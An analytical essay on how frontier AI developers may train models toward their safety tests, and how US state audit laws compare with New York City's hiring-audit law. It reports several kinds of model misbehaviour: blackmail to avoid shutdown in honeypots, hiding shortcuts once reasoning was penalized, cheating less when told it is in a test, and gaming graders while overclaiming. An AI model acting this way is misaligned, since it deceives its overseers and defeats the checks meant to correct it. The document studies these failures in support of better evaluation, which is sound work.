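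For the November assessment, Anthropic gave METR much more: internal benchmark scores, data on training and computing power, forecasts and interviews with staff. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and could tell readers when redactions affected either. It took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

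Anthropic kept some control over the scope. Partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR noted that criticizing redactions could lead companies to deny it access in the future. Bias auditors face a stronger version of this pressure because their clients can hire someone else.

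Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, and it deserves some weight from anyone worried about a race to build more powerful AI. The redactions also did not spare the company from criticism, because METR still published its unwelcome conclusions. But they could conceal a mistake in METR's reasoning, and readers have no way to check.

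On December 4, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied to a British House of Commons committee that had asked about the redactions. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work hard for others to verify. A second reviewer could solve this problem by reading the full evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors. But White declined to give the committee either the unredacted report or the missing information.

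## Training a model toward its safety tests

A developer trains the model as well as testing it, so it can change a safety score long before anyone reports it. It can train the model on material that resembles the test, keep whichever version scores best, or penalize the visible sign of a problem. Any of these can improve the score without improving how the model behaves in real use, and the developer may not notice.

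### Training on scenarios like the test

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of Claude. The researchers used three honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, in which Claude Sonnet 4 had the opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

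The researchers first tried the obvious fix, which was to train the model on examples of the assistant resisting temptation in scenarios structured like the honeypots. Claude wrote tens of thousands of these scenarios. They then tried examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons. Finally, they tried examples in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice.

| Added training material | Amount | Average misbehaviour on the three honeypots |
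|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, assistant resists | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, assistant resists and gives reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two rows are equally good by this measure, but Anthropic also has an automated assessment that covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on the test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on that assessment, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Kutasov and colleagues call test-like training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

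Training on the advice material may have generalised better partly because its answers were better, not only because it was unlike the test. Claude rewrote those answers to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, and without that step the misbehaviour rate on the honeypots was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. Another limitation is that the wider assessment was Anthropic's own.

Anthropic's researchers have separate evidence that the reasons a model is taught affect what it learns from examples. They taught models different explanations for the same preferences about cheese, then trained them on identical examples of those preferences. The models generalized differently on unrelated subjects such as art and transportation, so a set of good examples doesn't by itself determine what a model learns.

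Anthropic used the test-like scenarios to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. Those models also differ from Sonnet 4.5 in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4, though it supports the same conclusion. A later post on Anthropic's research blog describes other simulated workplaces in which agents altered records or hid a code change, failures that a blackmail score would not reveal.

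Training close to the test is sometimes right. If users have found a particular trick for making a model ignore its rules, the developer can reasonably train against that trick, as Kutasov and colleagues say. They object to doing the same with the honeypots because they regard blackmail as a symptom of a much broader failure. The face-analysis companies may have faced the same choice when they fixed their systems' performance on the one task that auditors had tested.

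### Keeping the version that scores best

A developer that trains many versions of a model and keeps the one that misbehaves least in a test tends to overestimate that version's safety, for the same reason that the fairest-looking of ten lending models is usually less fair than it looks. This can happen in honest research. Kutasov and colleagues write that trying many variants of their training data was one of the most important parts of their work. If they preferred variants that did well on the honeypots, the honeypot score probably overstates the chosen variant's safety a little, which is another reason to give more weight to the wider assessment.

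The effect can also favour caution. For its tests of biological weapons skills, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gives the highest score reached by any of several snapshots (copies of the model saved during training), including a version without safeguards against harmful requests. A high score is the bad result here, so the rule makes the model look more dangerous, if anything. The same rule would make the model look better on a test of honesty. Unless the card specifies otherwise, its results come from the final snapshot, so Anthropic had little room to pick a favourable one when it wrote the card.

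### Penalizing what the model writes

Models that reason in writing before they answer sometimes write that they plan to cheat. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 study from OpenAI, found that a program that read another model's reasoning was much better at catching it cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions and outputs. If training penalizes such plans, a model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it.

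Google saw the second result by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning during a training run. The fullest figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026). Over the run, cheating-related language became 61 percent less common, but features of the model's solutions that suggest cheating became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

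If the 26 percent rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, a model that took 100 at the start would have taken 126 by the end. The number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Counting only the mentioned shortcuts would suggest that cheating had fallen by about 10 percent, when it had actually risen by 26 percent. Counting cheating-related words would make the model look even better.

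In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the model's reasoning, the model discussed cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop discussing cheating. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra cheating, because a model can also learn more shortcuts in ordinary training.

Google published this as a warning and cites it as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model.

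Anthropic has made a similar mistake more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means chain of thought, a model's written reasoning) collects the cases from Anthropic's disclosures. In about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, the software that calculates rewards had access to the model's reasoning. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate error had already exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's reasoning.

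It is unclear how much harm this did. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but one of its researchers guesses that these accidents are not the main cause. Anthropic's argument that its models were safe also depended little on reading their reasoning. The accidents matter more for a developer that wants to cite clean reasoning as evidence of good behaviour, because it would first have to show that training had not taught the model to keep its reasoning clean.

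### When a model recognizes a test

Because models can sometimes tell a test from real use, a safety score may partly reflect how recognizable the test is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of situations it takes to be real and in 1 percent of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 40 percent of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 6.4 percent. If further training teaches it to recognize 80 percent of them, the measured rate falls to 2.8 percent, although its behaviour in real use has not improved.

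Redwood Research warns that training on honeypots could teach a model what a honeypot looks like instead of how to behave well, especially if the developer produces the training scenarios and the tests by the same method. The model's misbehavior score on the tests could fall in either case.

Recent Claude models seem to be getting better at recognizing tests. According to the Sonnet 5 system card, the model's internal calculations largely distinguish tests from real use, though Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour by June 2026. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released later that year, Anthropic examined the model's internals to find cases in which it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports such cases in 43 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, up from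 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

These figures don't measure whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. The essay's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of either. This is fair, because a reader who knows only that recognition affected 43 percent of an audit can't correct the audit's results.

An outside experiment shows what such an estimate could look like. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot that Anthropic's Claude Fable models were known to cheat on. Adding one sentence telling the model it was in a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 percent).

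The result comes from a couple of days' work, and its author calls it very tentative. It may also exaggerate the typical effect, because the added sentence was the most obvious hint from an earlier set of experiments. Other results in the same post are consistent with it, though. Across a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But Fable 5.2 did exploit unintended flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task, and the author had the impression that it lied and overclaimed about as much as Opus 5.5 did. One task is weak evidence, but it suggests that at least part of the improvement was confined to situations that look like traps.

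### Gaming by the model and gaming by the developer

OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about the grading or oversight behind a task. Such reasoning is not harmful in itself, but a model would need it to get around a safeguard on purpose, which it can do without its developer's knowledge. A developer can also game a test, even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested, by training the model on similar scenarios and advertising the score.

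In Google's run, the model learned not to mention its cheating because silence earned more reward. Whatever went on inside the model, Google was responsible for setting that reward, though it did so by mistake, and only Google could decide whether to count the drop in mentions of cheating as progress. If it had announced a 61 percent improvement in honesty while knowing that the model was taking shortcuts without mentioning them, that would have been deliberate gaming. Instead, Google reported the figures that made the improvement look false.

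None of these cases meets the standard for deliberate gaming. Google's error and Anthropic's exposed reasoning were accidents, and both companies disclosed them. Anthropic intentionally trained Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios, but its aim was most likely to stop the behaviour, and its researchers published the evidence that the training had worked only narrowly. A developer that does the same now has a weaker defence, because those results have been public since May 2026.

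Almost all of this evidence comes from companies that reported their own problems. A developer that never compares its honeypot score with anything else would find no problems to report, like a company that never pilots its fraud model.

### What better tests would cost

The most direct safeguard is a held-out test, which the developer uses neither to train the model nor to choose between versions. The test has to use a different kind of scenario from the training material. Anthropic's training scenarios were not copies of its three honeypots, so the honeypots were held out in the narrow sense, but their results were still misleading.

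Held-out tests are expensive because, like a regulator's confidential test set, they become less useful with use. Once a developer has trained a model against a fault that a test exposed, it needs a new test. The tests also have to be large. If a model misbehaves in 1 percent of situations, a test of 100 scenarios has a 37 percent chance of missing the problem, and it takes about 300 scenarios to reduce that chance to 5 percent.

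Developers could also state next to each safety score whether they had trained on similar material, as Kutasov and colleagues do for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Such a statement is easy to add, though developers would have to admit that a good score means less than it seems to. Knowing what happened in training is harder. Anthropic, for example, did not notice for a long time that its reward software had access to some of the model's reasoning.

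Redwood Research estimates that finding this error would have taken one person a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for preventing it would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Its simplest suggestion is to inspect 100 random examples of what the reward software receives. If 8 percent are faulty, the chance of seeing at least one is above 99.9 percent. For the earlier error, which affected fewer than one in 10,000 examples, the chance is below 1 percent. A developer could look for rare errors automatically by changing only the reasoning in many examples and checking whether the reward changes. Redwood describes its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic as wild speculation, so the estimates are rough, but a frontier developer could easily spare several times that effort.

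Developers have a harder time training toward tests built by outsiders, provided the outsiders keep the scenarios private. Anthropic ran most of the Sonnet 5 evaluations itself, while Google's report has separate sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Keeping scenarios private also makes it harder for developers to fix the problems the tests find, as in face analysis. Outside testers need time with a model before its release, which delays the developer, and they need money and patience. The Fable 5.2 experiment tried only one added sentence because the tests were expensive to run, and its author at first mistook some real cheating for a fault in the grading software because the model's explanations seemed so honest.

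Developers could run the same kind of paired test themselves, with and without a hint that the situation is a test, and publish both rates. Each test would then need about twice as many runs. The model may also recognize some tests without the hint, so the measured difference could be too small.

A developer that leaves the written reasoning out of training gives up an easy way to discourage bad plans, and its models will go on discussing shortcuts in text that staff, auditors and sometimes journalists can read. Penalizing those discussions might make a model look cleaner, so Google's policy depends on its willingness to publish results that look worse.

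## Audit laws for frontier developers compared with New York's hiring law

Three US states have passed laws on how frontier developers manage and report catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The European Union has a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with its AI Act. These laws and the code fix some weaknesses of New York City's Local Law 144, such as the lack of a public register. But the city wrote the formula for its bias audits, while frontier developers write most of the standard they have to meet.

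The state laws share much of their wording, and DLA Piper (2026) sees them as an emerging national standard for transparency. Each covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, which is a written set of procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

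The table's answers for the states come from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* as introduced in January 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | Local Law 144 | California | New York State | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies? | The employer | The developer, from its own figures | The developer, which must then register | The developer, which must then register | The developer must notify the European Commission, which can also designate models |
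| Who sets the standard? | The city sets a formula but no pass mark | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, following the code's procedure |
| Who picks and pays the auditor? | The employer or vendor | No audit | No audit | The developer | The developer picks outside evaluators |
| What may the auditor see? | Not specified | – | – | All materials "reasonably necessary" | Enough to test the model |
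| What does the public see? | Selection rates and impact ratios | Framework and risk summaries | Framework and risk summaries | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where needed |
| What follows a bad result? | Nothing under this law | A fine of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework | The same, rising to $3 million for later violations | As in New York | The developer should not proceed, and the Commission can fine it for breaching the AI Act |

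A California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch". An earlier version would have required annual independent audits, according to LegiPlex, but the enacted law does not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois's audit requirement the most significant difference between its law and those of the other two states.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is stricter in some respects. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators. They also agree not to proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable. But each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and developers that don't sign can try to show compliance with the AI Act in another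 way.

### Which models the state laws cover

The state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Outsiders can't measure that total. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year were below the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the computing used to train them had typically been too high.

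Under the law's definition, those models are not frontier models, so the developer does not have to publish transparency reports for them. This could produce the same null compliance as in New York, because someone who finds no report can't tell whether the developer broke the law or the model fell below the threshold. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, so there is no sign that it uses the threshold to avoid disclosure.

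The definition also doesn't mention computing power that a developer uses on one model so that another can be trained on its answers. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations on a large model and 5 × 10^25 on a smaller one that learns from it. The total is 1.4 × 10^26, but the developer could argue that neither model is covered. Nobody is known to have used this argument to avoid the law.

California partly addresses this by requiring its Department of Technology to review the definition every year and aim for one that people outside the company can verify. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have registered. A similar list would have helped with Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98 percent use applicant-tracking software, which often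 includes automated screening. But the new lists identify developers, not models, so they don't solve the problem of a model just below the threshold.

The penalty for not registering is also small. At $1,000 a day, it comes to $365,000 a year, which is less than the $547,500 an employer could owe under Local Law 144 and equals 0.07 percent of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue. The EU's approach seems better because its threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk is a tenth as high, and the Commission can designate a model that the developer has not reported.

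### What an Illinois auditor certifies

The auditor in Illinois checks whether a developer has complied with section 10 of the Act, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and public statements. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" and, if there were material deviations, describe them, give the reasons for them and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given senior staff real authority over compliance. The report lists the people who did the work, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kind of information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs it to certify the results.

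The auditor does not have to decide whether the model is safe. Section 10 requires a framework to describe how the developer sets its danger thresholds, but does not limit what those thresholds can be. The law firm Akerman, writing before the governor signed the bill, likewise read the audit as a check on whether developers follow their own stated protocols.

Suppose two developers use the same test of bioweapons knowledge. The first promises extra safeguards for any model that scores above 20 percent, and the second promises them only above 60 percent. Each releases a model that scores 40 percent, without the safeguards. The auditor reports a material deviation at the first company and compliance at the second, even though the danger is the same. An auditor of xAI's 2025 policy would have checked whether a model's dishonesty rate was below one half, without having to ask whether that was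 a sensible limit.

This gives developers a reason to promise less. They can also change a promise after they see a result, because all three states let a developer modify its framework and wait up to 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A developer whose model exceeds a threshold on March 1 could raise the threshold on March 2, release the model on March 3 and publish the change at the end of the month. The auditor might find that the developer had followed the framework in force on the day of release. This is only a possible loophole, and a developer that used it would have to defend the change in public.

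The audit reaches further than the framework in one respect. Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable, so an auditor checking compliance with the whole section has to consider what the company told the public. The auditor can also see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. Anthropic's statement that AI had "not yet" doubled its research speed would be a natural test case, because the private version of that report was worded less confidently than the public one. An Illinois auditor could at least compare the two, though it is debatable whether the statement was legally misleading.

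A bias audit under Local Law 144 gives readers a measurement, such as an impact ratio of 0.6, and leaves them to judge it. An Illinois audit will give them a judgment about the company's conduct and need not include any new measurement of the model. It can show that a company broke a promise, which an impact ratio cannot. But readers could easily take "substantially complied" to mean "safe", just as readers of some New York audits could take "passed" to mean that a tool treated everyone equally.

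### The auditor's independence and access

Illinois lets the developer choose and pay its auditor, as New York City does. The fee can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. Read literally, though, the ban on financial interests covers the auditing firm but not its staff, whose conflicts the firm only has to disclose. A former employee of the developer who still owned shares in it could therefore work on the audit. The Act also doesn't expressly stop an auditor from selling the developer other services, an arrangement that was one of the problems at Enron.

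Assigning auditors from a central pool, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would be a stronger safeguard. Illinois will charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering the Act, so the legislature could add auditors' fees to that charge and let the state choose the auditors.

The access rules are a clear improvement on Local Law 144, which has none. But the Act refers to "materials" and doesn't expressly give an auditor the right to question staff or run tests on the model. Documents alone may not be enough. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions about its risk report. An Illinois auditor could argue that such answers are reasonably necessary, and a cooperative developer would probably agree.

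The developer also makes the redactions. It must publish the redacted report within 30 days, and even the state agency and the attorney general are entitled only to a redacted copy. The developer must explain what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. The Act doesn't require the auditor to say whether the redactions make the report misleading, though METR was able to do so in its November assessment of Anthropic. Requiring one sentence on this from the auditor would take almost no work and reveal no secrets.

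Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, and members of the public can't sue under the Illinois or New York law. There is a real risk that violations will go unpunished, because enforcement of Local Law 144 largely depended on complaints and hardly any came. California and Illinois reduce this risk by protecting employees who report violations, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law has no such protection. Illinois developers must also keep the unredacted audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model, plus five years. Employee protections and record-keeping rules could matter a lot if a developer games its framework, because proof of intent usually comes from inside the company.

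### Remedies from the fairness record

Gerchick and colleagues ended their study of New York's audits with ten recommendations for future laws. Most also make sense for frontier developers, and Illinois has adopted some of them at least in part:

| Recommendation for bias audits | What Illinois requires of frontier developers |
|---|---|
| Put all audits in a central repository and at standard web addresses | Developers send redacted reports to the state but publish them on their own websites |
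| Keep old audits public | Developers keep unredacted copies, but old reports need not stay public |
| Use a standard, machine-readable format | This applies to risk summaries, not to audit reports |
| Cover more protected groups | The law covers only catastrophic risks |
| Give auditors more access | Auditors get all materials reasonably necessary |
| Analyse missing demographic data | Nothing comparable for tests that a developer skipped |
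| Explain how data was combined, and use realistic measures | The auditor explains its methods, but the developer chooses the measures |
| Publish guidelines for verdicts | The Act does not define "substantially complied" |
| Disclose who is responsible for acting on results | The auditor assesses internal controls |
| Require action and enforce the law | The state can fine a developer that breaks its framework |

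Gerchick and colleagues had to drop one audit from their dataset because it disappeared from a website before they had saved it properly, and nobody was required to preserve old versions. For frontier developers, preserving old frameworks matters at least as much as preserving old audits. Anyone who wants to know whether a company loosened a threshold just before a release needs both the old and new versions of its framework, and none of the three state laws requires the company to keep the old one online.

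The last recommendation, that employers register a compliant audit *before* they use a tool, goes further than Illinois law. Illinois requires only one audit a year, so a developer could release several models between audits, and a deviation might become public months after the release. Gerchick and colleagues concede that many of their proposals would be hard to carry out and that all ten together would probably not be enough. They also mention possible reforms such as licensing auditors and paying people who find bias.

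Black and colleagues also suggest pre-registration, in which a company commits to its tests before it runs them. A frontier developer could register which version of a model it will test, how many attempts it will allow and what score would trigger extra safeguards. If it registered 20 attempts and then reported the result of one, an Illinois auditor could record a deviation. Such an audit only checks whether a company kept its promises, so more specific promises would make it much more useful. A dishonest developer could still run the test privately and register it afterwards, so the auditor would need to compare the registration date with the company's computer logs. Black and colleagues warn that pre-registration has important limits outside controlled experiments.

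Courts have long expected people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity is not due to chance. Black and colleagues want companies that claim to be fair to meet a similar standard. If the same standard applied to safety tests, developers would have to report the uncertainty as well as the score. For example, a developer that found no misbehaviour in 100 scenarios would have to add that the true rate could still be about 3 percent.

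New York may be able to require some of this without a new law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the state Department of Financial Services' rulemaking power as broad. The amending bill lets the department's new AI office consider extra reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. A rule requiring developers to publish their test plans in advance would seem to fit.

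### Safety cases and levels of assurance

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also began requiring one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Black and colleagues want to do for fairness, and gives an auditor something more specific to examine than a general framework. If the argument depends on a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, the auditor can ask how often the filter fails and whether the developer tested it on people trying hard to get around it.

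The developer still writes the argument and may leave out evidence that would weaken it. An Illinois auditor could confirm that a safety case existed and that the right executive had approved it, without judging whether it was convincing. Lawmakers who want auditors to make that judgment would have to require it in the law.

The 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance so that readers can judge how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest, level 1, is a time-limited audit with restricted access, roughly like much of today's outside testing. The highest involves continuous checks that should work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. This is a good remedy for audit washing, because a company that announced a level 1 audit would disclose how little the auditor could rule out. But the levels won't help if the company that pays for the audit can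 also pressure the auditor to assign a higher one. The state or an independent body would have to define the levels and check some of the auditors' decisions.

### Objections to mandatory audits

Audit fees give developers this large only a weak reason to object. METR's most detailed assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Even at $1 million per person-year, that would be about $520,000, or 0.1 percent of the lowest revenue that brings a developer under the Illinois law. If an audit had to finish before each release, the delay could cost far more than the fee. The state could limit that cost by requiring a full audit once a year and a shorter check before a release that crosses a danger threshold.

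Secrecy is a stronger objection. An audit report that explained how to speed up AI research, or how to get around a safeguard, could do harm. The Illinois law therefore lets developers require auditors to work on the premises, limit their notes and keep what they learn confidential. But an auditor who can't copy data may be unable to recheck a calculation later, so a developer could use these limits to obstruct an unwelcome audit. A reasonable compromise would be to let the auditor keep working papers on a secure computer at the developer's offices, where a second auditor could inspect them.

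Developers have good reason not to hand over a model's weights, since a thief who obtained them could run the model without any safeguards. Most audits don't need a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues, cited by Gerchick and colleagues, propose letting auditors run whatever tests they like through a remote connection without seeing the weights. The connection would need its own security, but it would give auditors much more than the black-box access they often have now.

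The shortage of qualified auditors may be the hardest problem. Even in New York, where the required calculation is simple, Gerchick and colleagues found only 11 auditors, and three of them produced 56 percent of the reports. Illinois requires auditors to have experience with experts in the safety of frontier models, and many of those experts work for the developers or might want to. It helps that there are few developers to audit, and guaranteed yearly demand should attract new firms. But the first audits will probably depend on a few people, so the state should be strict about their conflicts of interest.

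Finally, a test written into law can become useless within a year or two. Claude Opus 4.6 became too capable for Anthropic's tests of AI research ability to be useful, and legislators would have been slower than the company to replace them. This is a good reason not to put particular tests into legislation, but it doesn't mean developers should choose all their own. If a safety regulator had the staff and enough access to the models, it could run hidden, regularly refreshed tests like the ones Black and colleagues propose for fairness.
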